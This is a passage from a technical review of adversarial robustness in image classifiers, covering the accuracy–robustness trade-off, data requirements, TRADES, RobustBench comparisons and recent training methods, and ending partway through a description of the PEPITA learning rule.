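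Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that real classes do overlap. They give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show a dog from behind. No classifier can be right about every such image, and the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve is called the Bayes error. Robustness requires each image's label to apply to everything within ε of it. Where classes are close, this requirement makes them overlap more and can raise the Bayes error.

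Zhang and Sun estimate that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of images for which a proof rules out adversarial examples, cannot exceed 67.49%. The best method they cite reached 62.84% in 2023. If the classes were more than 2ε apart, extending each by ε would create no overlap, so the ceiling depends on how much the classes already overlap. They estimated the classes with kernel density estimation, which replaces each sample with a small cloud of probability and adds up the clouds. In 3,072 dimensions, the estimate depends heavily on the clouds' width, and wide clouds overlap even where the real classes do not. The ceiling is therefore no more certain than the claim that the classes are separated.

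### How much more data robustness needs

Even if a robust classifier exists, learning it may take more data than learning an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two Gaussian classes centred on θ* and −θ*. Here θ* has d entries and length √d, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^¼.

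A single labelled example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Reaching a robust error of 1% under an ℓ∞ budget ε takes more examples, whose average then supplies the weights. The number needed grows as

n ∝ ε²√d

for budgets up to ¼, except that one example is still enough when ε is below about ¼·d^(−¼).

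The difference arises because noise in the weights increases how far an attacker can change the score. In an example with d = 10,000 and σ = 5, every entry of θ* is +1 or −1 and the attack budget ε is 0.5. With weights from one example, the score of a new input (multiplied by its label) averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. But the attacker can lower the score by about 20,300, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so almost every attacked input is misclassified. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, and therefore how far the attacker can lower the score. With five examples robust accuracy is a little over half, and with ten it exceeds 99%.

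No learning algorithm can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust accuracy is at most about 50%, which a classifier can reach by always giving the same answer. In the proof, the attacker shifts each input against the best estimate of θ* that the training examples allow, so the two classes look the same to anyone who has seen only those examples. Replacing backpropagation with another learning rule would not remove this limit.

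The limit depends on the kind of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of these values undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one training example is again enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images that networks needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference. A learning rule that appears to give robustness with few training images on MNIST may therefore fail to do so on colour photographs.

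Much of the extra data does not need labels. In self-training, a classifier trained on a few labelled examples assigns labels to the rest. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows that, in the same Gaussian model, this procedure achieves high robust accuracy where the labelled examples alone could give only trivial robustness. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) finds that a similar procedure needs as many unlabelled examples as the original algorithm needed labelled ones, up to a constant factor. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the gap between clean and robust learning to a more general family of Gaussian models.

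The gap can also be far larger than √d. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a problem for any number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, the problem has 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is a fixed, arbitrary function of them. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number. An ordinary classifier can be perfectly accurate using only the sign of the last feature, but an attacker can erase that feature.

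A robust classifier must correctly label each of the 4.2 million combinations of the other features, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Averaged over all such functions, any learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%. Inputs from different classes always differ by 2 in at least one feature, so the classes are fully separated in the sense of Yang and colleagues. Separation therefore guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but not that an algorithm can learn it.

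Experiments on images also point to a shortage of data. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images. Its accuracy under attack was 50 points lower on test images than on training images. They also trained a network using the test images and their labels, and it reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. Because the test data was used in training, this result shows only that the architecture can represent a robust classifier for those images.

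Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap. On SVHN it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.66% clean accuracy, still about 2.6 points higher than the TRADES network. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that a 10-step PGD attack cannot measure true robustness. The published version reports similar conclusions with a second gradient attack, but its robust accuracies may still be too high.

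Prach and Lampert avoided this problem by measuring certified accuracy. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, even though they held total computation fixed. They also removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most. The remaining directions held about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them still reached about 85% test accuracy.

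They then combined those faint directions with the 16 strongest. Ordinary training gave 86% clean accuracy on this version of the data, while robust training gave only 35% certified accuracy. This result fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, but a shortage of data could also explain it. If the stronger patterns carry the same information as the faint ones but take more images to learn, enough data would eliminate the loss of clean accuracy from robust training.

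### How adversarial training can raise clean error

A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy more directly than a loss of clean accuracy, but Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* how it can also reduce clean accuracy. They study linear regression without noise, where the true coefficients θ* predict every output exactly, and consider only perturbations that leave the correct output unchanged. The best predictor is therefore perfectly accurate and robust.

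Their example has three features and one training input, (0, 0, 1). The true coefficients are θ* = (1, 0, 1), so the correct output is 1. Many sets of coefficients fit this example, and the learner picks the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm, (0, 0, 1), as gradient descent does when it starts from zero. Adding a perturbed version of the input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, changes the solution. The perturbation is large only to keep the arithmetic simple. To fit both examples, the first two coefficients must sum to 1, and the smallest-norm solution splits this equally, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1).

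The new predictor resists the perturbation, but its second coefficient has moved away from the true value of 0. How much this matters depends on how large each feature typically is. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and the average squares of the first two are 1 and 10. The clean error is the squared error in each coefficient, weighted by these averages:

ordinary training: 1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1

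with the perturbed example: 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75

The added example was correctly labelled and the robust solution was available, yet clean error nearly tripled. In general, if the average squares are λ₁ and λ₂, adding this example raises clean error whenever

λ₂(θ₁* − 3θ₂*) > λ₁(3θ₁* − θ₂*)

The harm to clean accuracy disappears if the features are uncorrelated and have equal average squares, or if there are enough examples to determine every coefficient. The first condition may help explain why Javanmard and colleagues found that adversarial training could reduce clean error when data were scarce, since their features were independent with equal variance.

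Robust self-training uses unlabelled inputs to correct the learner's preference. An ordinary model first labels them. A second model must then fit the original data and resist perturbations while staying as close as possible to those labels. In the example, the first two coefficients must still sum to 1. Changing the second alters predictions on the unlabelled inputs more, because its feature is larger, so most of the correction is made to the first. The result is about (0.91, 0.09, 1). Its clean error of 0.09 is lower than the ordinary model's, even though that model supplied the labels.

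Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and its robust error equals its clean error. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, measuring robust accuracy with a 20-step gradient attack.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
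|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With adversarial training, the extra unlabelled images raised both clean and robust accuracy and narrowed the gap in clean accuracy with an ordinary model from 7.9 points to 3.4. The gap is 4.6 points if the ordinary model also uses the unlabelled images, which is a fairer comparison. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard adversarial training and ordinary training shrank as the labelled training set grew. They take this as a sign that the gap could vanish with unlimited data, although it could also level off above zero.

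### Changing the training target

Adversarial training might also lose accuracy because its objective is wrong. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the usual loss compares a model's output on a perturbed input x′ with the correct label probabilities for the original input x. The correct probabilities for x′ may differ from those for x, even when the most likely label is the same.

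Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for one image and 0.7 for another, and an attacker can change either image into the other within the perturbation budget. The usual target compares the model's output on the attacked image x′ with the correct probabilities for the original image x. A model that outputs the exact probabilities can then be off by 0.2, while a model that outputs 0.8 for both images is off by only 0.1. Training therefore favors the second model, even though it is wrong about both images. Pang and colleagues propose a target called SCORE, which compares the output on x′ with the correct probabilities for x′. Under SCORE, the exact model is off by 0 and the second model by 0.1.

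Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so SCORE cannot be minimised directly. Pang and colleagues show that if a proper distance measures the errors, SCORE differs from the usual robust loss by at most a constant C, the average over inputs of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering the robust loss therefore reduces SCORE at first, but pushing it below C makes the model too smooth and SCORE rises again. They replaced the standard measure of difference between probabilities with squared error, and in some versions capped the loss. With both changes, a TRADES network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.47% to 83.75% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.57%. The gain in clean accuracy is only a small part of what robust training usually loses.

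The redefinition also leaves the measured trade-off unchanged. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label stays the same within the budget, in which case SCORE and the usual definition give identical robust accuracies. If the correct label changed, as in the narrow strips of Zhang and colleagues, a SCORE-style test would remove the conflict by letting the classifier's prediction change too. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off can persist when data are limited.

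The training target in *Robust Alignment* allows a network's internal activity to shift in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the final label stays the same. The paper reports better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods on three image datasets. This supports the view that standard adversarial training makes internal activity more uniform than robustness requires.

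### Human vision as an existence argument

People recognise objects accurately, and perturbations within the usual budgets do not change what they see. Raghunathan et al. conclude that the human visual system is an accurate and robust classifier, as do Prach and Lampert. If so, the Gaussian models in which no such classifier exists cannot fully describe photographs.

Human performance is imperfect evidence that accuracy and robustness can coexist. People supply the labels for these datasets, so their accuracy is high partly by definition, and they can still misclassify small or ambiguous images. Their robustness is also less well tested than a network's, because an attacker can follow the gradient of a network's loss but cannot compute one for a person. A better attack might lower human robust accuracy too.

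Human vision is also weak evidence of what a network can learn from 50,000 small photographs, because people learn from years of continuous visual experience. Prach and Lampert's construction shows that a robust classifier can exist even when no algorithm can learn it from limited data. They cite a 2024 scaling study which concluded that matching human robustness on CIFAR-10 with existing techniques would take far more computing power than training the large language models of the time.

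More direct evidence comes from networks trained to resemble human vision. Feng, Linsley and colleagues, in *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, tested "harmonization", which trains a network to rely on the parts of an image that people use to recognise an object. Harmonization and adversarial training both increased the average size of the smallest perturbation that changed a network's decision, but only the harmonized networks kept their accuracy on ImageNet. This supports the claim that networks can gain some robustness without losing clean accuracy. However, harmonized networks may still be less robust than adversarially trained ones by the usual measure (accuracy under perturbations up to a fixed size), because a larger average does not guarantee high accuracy at that size.

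## Measured losses in networks trained with backpropagation

Theory hasn't settled how much clean accuracy a network must lose when it is trained for robustness, but the loss can be measured in existing networks. Bunzel measured it for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. The estimates depend on which ordinary model serves as the comparison, and for three of the four combinations of dataset and perturbation budget, the largest is more than twice the smallest.

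### Robust models and their ordinary counterparts

Bunzel took three ordinary accuracies from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results: the best, the median, and the median of the ten best. Bunzel also looked up the ordinary accuracy of each robust model's architecture, or of a similar one where no figure existed. The last four columns of the table give the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

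| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss against best ordinary model | Against median ordinary model | Against same or similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
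| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy is lost to robust training. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model classifies 99.50% of test images correctly, but ordinary WideResNets, the architecture used for most robust CIFAR-10 models, reach only about 95% to 96%. Replacing the best model with a typical robust one lowers accuracy by 12 points, but more than a third of that loss comes from the change of architecture. On ImageNet, the share is about half. Restricting the comparison to ordinary models from the same year or earlier changes almost nothing, because an ordinary model had already reached 99.37% on CIFAR-10 in 2019. The median of the listed accuracies is a poor reference for ImageNet, because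 they range from 38.1% to 91.0% and include models trained on only one or a few examples of each class.

The similar-architecture figure for CIFAR-100 is too high. Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy for WideResNet-70-16 (70 layers deep and 16 times the standard width) and substituted that of WideResNet-40-8, which is 95.34% on CIFAR-10. Bunzel's reported losses imply the same 95.34% baseline on CIFAR-100, where an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. The most robust CIFAR-100 model in the survey has 75.13% clean accuracy, so it appears to lose 20.2 points, but it would lose 5.6 against the 80.75% baseline. The average over exact matches avoids this error, but only ten CIFAR-100 models have an exact match.

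Other choices in these comparisons make the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. The ImageNet baselines use the original training recipes, although newer recipes give the same architectures higher accuracy. Many robust CIFAR models also had millions of synthetic training images that the ordinary networks did not. Published baselines differ even for the same architecture. Bunzel uses 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists one at 94.78%. A robust WideResNet-28-10 with 93.69% clean accuracy loses 2.3 points against the first baseline and 1.1 against the second.

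Nearly every robust model loses clean accuracy. Of the 184 models matched to a baseline by architecture, only two exceed their baselines, each by about 0.4 points. The average loss has fallen over time. The mean clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 84.56% for those from 2020 to 91.42% for those from 2024. On ImageNet the mean rose from 60.25% to 77.35%, while the best ordinary model improved by less than a point.

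### The current leaders

Bunzel's survey ends with models from 2024, and in April 2026 a model from that year still led the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench. The model, a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

Bunzel ranks a different model first, with 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. This model is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added operation, MeanSparse, that removes small deviations from the average in the network's internal activity. Such an operation can block the gradient an attacker needs. When evaluators computed gradients using a smooth approximation of it, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network, so MeanSparse had brought no measurable improvement.

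AutoAttack also overstated the robustness of a MeanSparse network on CIFAR-100. The RobustBench table lists its robust accuracy as 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the adapted attack. The network it modifies, a WideResNet-70-16 by Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), ranks first, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, the most robust model in Bunzel's survey has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. That model also uses MeanSparse, so its robust accuracy may be overstated.

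### Training budgets and the trade-off curve

Comparing published models can't show what causes the loss, because the models differ in too many ways. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* reports a more controlled comparison, in which the same networks were trained with five different budgets and otherwise identical settings. A training budget of zero means ordinary training. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at 8/255 for every training budget.

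| Training budget | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 0.00% | 95.37% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 7.12% | 94.67% | 7.42% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 17.95% | 93.22% | 19.96% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 26.78% | 90.91% | 31.49% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 31.29% | 86.40% | 37.51% |

Each pair of columns gives the trade-off curve for one architecture. As robustness increases, each further point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. For ResNet-18, raising the training budget from 1/255 to 2/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points and raises robust accuracy by 10.8. Raising it from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points and raises robust accuracy by only 4.5. A network that loses little clean accuracy may therefore have an ordinary trade-off and simply be weakly robust.

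The larger network has the better trade-off curve. A WideResNet-28-10 trained at 4/255 is about as robust as a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255, but its clean accuracy is 6.8 points higher. This gap is as large as many of the losses that robust training causes, so a difference in network size could easily hide an effect of the learning rule or be mistaken for one.

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, clean accuracy drops by a total of 11.0 points for ResNet-18 and 9.0 for WideResNet-28-10. On CIFAR-100 the two networks lose 19.8 and 18.1 points, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes, they lose 8.9 and 10.0. The drop does not always grow with the number of classes. With a budget of 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 loses less than 0.2 points, so an experiment with a small budget could find almost no trade-off even with backpropagation.

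### The TRADES loss

TRADES also moves a network along the curve, but by changing the loss. Zhang and colleagues derived it by splitting robust error into natural and boundary error. For a network that gives class probabilities p(x), training solves

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + η) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The second is a penalty for changing the output when an attacker changes the input. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

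KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when p and q are equal. The correct label y appears only in the first term, so the attack inside TRADES searches for the perturbation that changes the output most, whether or not the original output was correct.

The total loss is the clean loss plus the penalty multiplied by a weight β. Suppose there are two classes and a confident network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image but 0.4 after an attack, so the attack makes it misclassify the image. Its clean loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and its penalty is 0.551. A cautious network gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, so it still classifies the attacked image correctly. Its clean loss is 0.357 and its penalty is 0.022. With β = 0.2, the total losses are 0.215 for the confident network and 0.361 for the cautious one, so training favours the confident network. With β = 2, the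 totals are 1.207 and 0.400, so training favours the cautious network.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness* used these two weights on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. With a weight of 0.2, the network had 91.49% clean accuracy and 3.31% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. With a weight of 2, the figures were 81.92% and 41.50%. Neither result beats plain adversarial training, which gave 93.09% and 20.50% with a training budget of 1/255, and 84.07% and 43.10% with a budget of 8/255. The paper also cites Gowal and colleagues (2020), who found that changing the training budget alone gives trade-offs comparable to those of specially designed losses.

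In *Robust Alignment*, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES had 79.67% clean accuracy and 47.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for plain adversarial training. TRADES therefore moved the network along the trade-off curve, giving up 3.3 points of clean accuracy for only 0.9 points of robustness. Pretrained transformers show a similar trade-off with another loss, MART, which gives more weight to misclassified examples. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, replacing TRADES with MART lowered clean accuracy from 86.24% to 75.91% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.38% to 44.73%.

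### More images and larger networks

Extra training images have raised both clean and robust accuracy. The RobustBench tables for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 include several WideResNet-70-16 networks trained on different amounts of data.

| Additional training images | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% | 60.86% | 30.03% |
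| 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% | 63.56% | 34.64% |
| Real images | 91.10% | 65.87% | 69.15% | 36.88% |
| 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Networks trained with 50 million synthetic images have clean accuracy 8 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 14 points higher on CIFAR-100 than networks trained without them, and robust accuracy about 13 points higher on both. The networks come from different papers with different training details, so the synthetic images may not explain the whole improvement. But the improvement is large enough to leave little doubt that the trade-off curve moved.

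The 50 million images in the last row came from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images that resemble its training set. The quality of synthetic images matters as well as their number. An earlier WideResNet-70-16 trained on 100 million images from older generators has only 88.74% clean and 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

RobustBench does not count synthetic images as extra data if the generator was trained only on the original training set. Because such images contain no new observations of the world, the improvement from using them means that adversarial training on the 50,000 original images had not extracted all the information useful for robust classification. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bounds on the data needed for robustness still apply, but standard adversarial training with backpropagation had evidently not reached them. A new learning rule might also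 close part of that gap.

Larger networks help further. Trained with 300 million synthetic images, a WideResNet-82-8 by Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy, and their WideResNet-94-16 scored 0.6 and 2.1 points higher. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises such scaling results on CIFAR-10 as showing that robust accuracy grows with network and dataset size but levels off near 90%. Higher-quality synthetic images make training more efficient, while poor ones limit what scaling can achieve.

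The ceiling exists partly because some attacked images also fool people. By human standards, no classifier can correctly label both the original and the attacked version of such an image, which is a small real-world case of Zhang and colleagues' narrow strips. But the best network's robust accuracy is still about 16 points below this ceiling, so ambiguous images explain only a minority of its errors under attack.

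### Combining a robust and an ordinary classifier

Another way to recover clean accuracy is to run two networks on each image and combine their outputs. The simplest version takes a weighted average of the class probabilities:

p(x) = (1 − α) · p_ordinary(x) + α · p_robust(x)

This can help because the two networks fail on different inputs. Suppose α = 0.7 and the image shows a cat. On the clean image, the ordinary network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the robust network gives it only 0.4. The weighted average is 0.58, so the combined classifier is right. After an attack, the ordinary network gives "cat" a probability near zero, but the robust network gives it 0.8. The weighted average is 0.56, so the combined classifier is still right.

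With two classes, the average always picks the robust network's class if that network's probabilities differ by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.43 here. The method therefore needs a robust network that is more confident when it classifies an attacked image correctly than when it misclassifies a clean one. MixedNUTS, by Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), increases this difference in confidence by applying a nonlinear function to the robust network's outputs before averaging, without further training of either network.

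On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy for a MixedNUTS mixture of a robust WideResNet-70-16 and an ordinary ResNet-152. The best single WideResNet-70-16 has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, so the mixture is 7.9 points more accurate on clean images and only 0.9 points less accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for a single WideResNet-70-16 trained on the same number of synthetic images.

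A simple baseline for comparison is to send each image at random to either a robust or an ordinary network. Even with the best ordinary CIFAR-100 model in Bunzel's survey, which has 96.08% clean accuracy, matching the clean accuracy of MixedNUTS would require sending 38% of images to the ordinary network. Robust accuracy would fall from 42.66% to about 27%, because an attacker can fool the ordinary network on almost every image. MixedNUTS has far higher robust accuracy than this baseline at the same clean accuracy, so it does improve the trade-off. However, it needs a second, very large network, so its result is little evidence of what a single network can learn. An attack on a mixture must take both networks into account, and the robust accuracies above come from versions of AutoAttack adapted to do this.

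### Adversarial training methods from 2026

*Robust Alignment* changes both the perturbations and the loss. Its experiments on images near the decision boundary had shown that full-strength attacks on them lower clean accuracy without adding robustness. The resulting training method works as follows:

1. Find the training images that the network classifies correctly but that a much weaker attack than usual can change, and use a smaller, fixed perturbation for them.
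2. Make two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or flipping it, and attack each copy.
3. Blend the two attacked copies, taking a fraction t of one and 1 − t of the other.
4. Penalise the network if its output on this blend differs from the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked copies.

The last step encourages the output to change steadily as the input changes. On CIFAR-10, this raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. For WideResNet-28-10, the gains were 0.05 points in clean accuracy and 0.8 points under AutoAttack. Both accuracies rise, so the method improves the trade-off, but it recovers less than one point of the roughly 11-point loss in clean accuracy. Much of the gain may come from requiring consistent outputs for altered copies of the same input. An earlier method based on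 that idea reached 83.42% and 47.72% with ResNet-18, and the remaining differences are about as large as the variation between training runs.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness* trains a single network for many budgets. Its Threat Conditional Network takes the expected budget as a second input:

1. For each training step, draw a budget between 0 and 8/255, with zero drawn more often than the others.
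2. Convert the budget into a list of sine and cosine values, from which a small additional network computes a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel of internal activity h.
3. Replace h with (1 + Γ(ε)) · h + B(ε).
4. Attack the image within the chosen budget and update all the weights with backpropagation.

The paper's main comparison lists this network at 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but no single setting achieves both. When the network is configured for no attack, it reaches the 93.85% clean accuracy, but its accuracy under the attack is 11.68%. When it is configured for a budget of 8/255, it reaches 45.16% under the attack, but its clean accuracy falls to 87.44%. An attacker would not announce the budget, so a user has to choose one setting and accept lower accuracy on either clean or attacked images.

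With the setting fixed at 8/255, the conditional network still beats plain adversarial training under PGD, which gave 84.07% clean and 43.10% robust accuracy. The advantage disappears under AutoAttack, where the conditional network's robust accuracy is 25.28%. A ResNet-18 trained with plain adversarial training at 4/255 does better, with 26.78% robust accuracy and a higher clean accuracy of 88.51%. The drop is larger for WideResNet-28-10, from 46.63% under PGD to 24.47% under AutoAttack, compared with 37.51% under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training. The method therefore improves the trade-off only against weak attacks, and gradient masking is a likely explanation.

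SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, makes one-step adversarial training more reliable. One-step attacks always move the same distance, and a network can learn to classify correctly at exactly that distance while staying vulnerable closer in. SORA therefore varies the step:

1. Start from a random point near the image and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input.
2. Move each pixel value in the direction p = sign(g), by a random distance between 0 and a maximum α*.
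3. Run backpropagation on the result to update the weights, which also yields a second input gradient g′.
4. Compare the two gradients and set α* for the next batch.

The comparison uses the ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. If the loss rises in a straight line, g′ equals g and the ratio is 1. If the loss curves, the ratio usually falls. SORA keeps a running average v of this ratio and sets

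α* = min( α_max, 0.02 / (1 − v) )

whenever v is below 1, and uses α_max otherwise. For a budget of 8/255, α_max is 16/255. A ratio of 0.99 gives the full 16/255, while a ratio of 0.5 gives about 10/255 and a ratio of 0 about 5/255. The attack thus takes shorter steps where a long one might jump over the worst point.

On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, SORA reached 84.88% clean accuracy and 35.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Two earlier one-step methods had lower clean accuracy and less than 2% robust accuracy. On 100 classes of ImageNet, SORA reached 57.26% clean and 18.56% robust accuracy, compared with 48.26% and 17.18% for the more robust of the two earlier methods. SORA clearly improves the trade-off for one-step training. Teymourian and colleagues treat multi-step training as the upper limit for such methods, so SORA is mainly a way to approach, with less computation,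 a trade-off that backpropagation could already reach.

In one control experiment, removing the adaptive step size raised clean accuracy on PathMNIST from 84.69% to 89.93% but lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. A small loss of clean accuracy can therefore mean that robust training failed.

Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy when only some of the weights are trained. *Sparse Fine-Tuning* starts from a network with ordinary pretraining, runs one epoch of adversarial training to find the 5% of weights with the largest gradients, and then trains only those. This lowered a transformer's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.26% to 82.55% and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 41.61%. Adversarial training of all the weights gave 85.04% and 41.16%, so the sparse method was 2.5 points lower in clean accuracy and less than half a point higher in robustness. On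 a smaller transformer, it was worse on both measures. The sparse method needs less memory, but the paper acknowledges that the trade-off remains.

### What a comparison between learning rules requires

To show that another learning rule loses less accuracy than backpropagation, a study needs to compare the two on the same architecture, because a wider network alone can raise clean accuracy by nearly 7 points. It also needs to use the same training images, real and synthetic, for both rules, and test them with the same perturbation budget and norm.

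A fair test of a new learning rule needs a well-trained backpropagation network as its baseline. Two of the 2026 papers applied plain adversarial training to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Robust Alignment* measured 46.74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* measured 31.29%, although their clean accuracies differ by little more than a point. A new learning rule could beat the weaker baseline by 10 points and still be less robust than the stronger one. Part of the difference between the baselines probably comes from when training ended. Robustness on test images often declines late in adversarial training, and *Robust Alignment* reports the version of each network with the highest accuracy under PGD.

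Even then, a single pair of accuracies can't show that a new learning rule has a better trade-off. Suppose a ResNet-18 trained with the new rule has 92% clean accuracy after ordinary training, and 90% clean and 20% robust accuracy after adversarial training. It loses 2 points of clean accuracy, compared with 11 for backpropagation at a training budget of 8/255. But backpropagation's curve in the table of training budgets passes through about 22% robust accuracy at 90% clean accuracy, so backpropagation with a smaller budget would do slightly better. To show an advantage, researchers would have to train networks with both rules at several budgets and find that the new rule's curve lies above backpropagation's by more than the variation between runs, under an attack at least as strong as AutoAttack.

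## The comparison of PEPITA with backpropagation

Tristany Farinha and colleagues make the most direct claim that a learning rule can reduce the trade-off. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 21.2 points in networks trained with backpropagation, but by only 7.0 points in networks trained with PEPITA. The PEPITA networks also kept nearly all of their remaining accuracy under attack. This is so far beyond what the best robust networks achieve that it casts doubt on the attack. The smaller loss of clean accuracy depends on the same attack, because the networks were trained on the adversarial examples it produced.

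### How PEPITA learns

PEPITA stands for "Present the Error to Perturb the Input To modulate Activity". Dellaferrera and Kreiman (2022), in *Error-driven Input Modulation*, introduced it as a learning rule without a backward pass. The network processes each training example twice:

1. Feed the input x forward and record the activity of each layer, h₁ to h_L, where h_L is the output.
2. Subtract the target from the output to get the error e.
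3. Multiply e by a fixed random matrix F, which converts an error with one entry per class into a change with one entry per input value. Add this change to the input to get x + Fe.
4. Feed the modified input forward through the same weights and record the new activities, h̃₁ to h̃_L.
5. Compute an update for each layer from the two sets of activities.
6. Multiply each update by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights.

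The updates for the first layer, any later hidden layer l and the output layer are

ΔW₁ = (h₁ − h̃₁)(x + Fe)ᵀ

ΔW_l = (h_l − h̃_l)(h̃_{l−1})ᵀ

ΔW_L = e(h̃_{L−1})ᵀ

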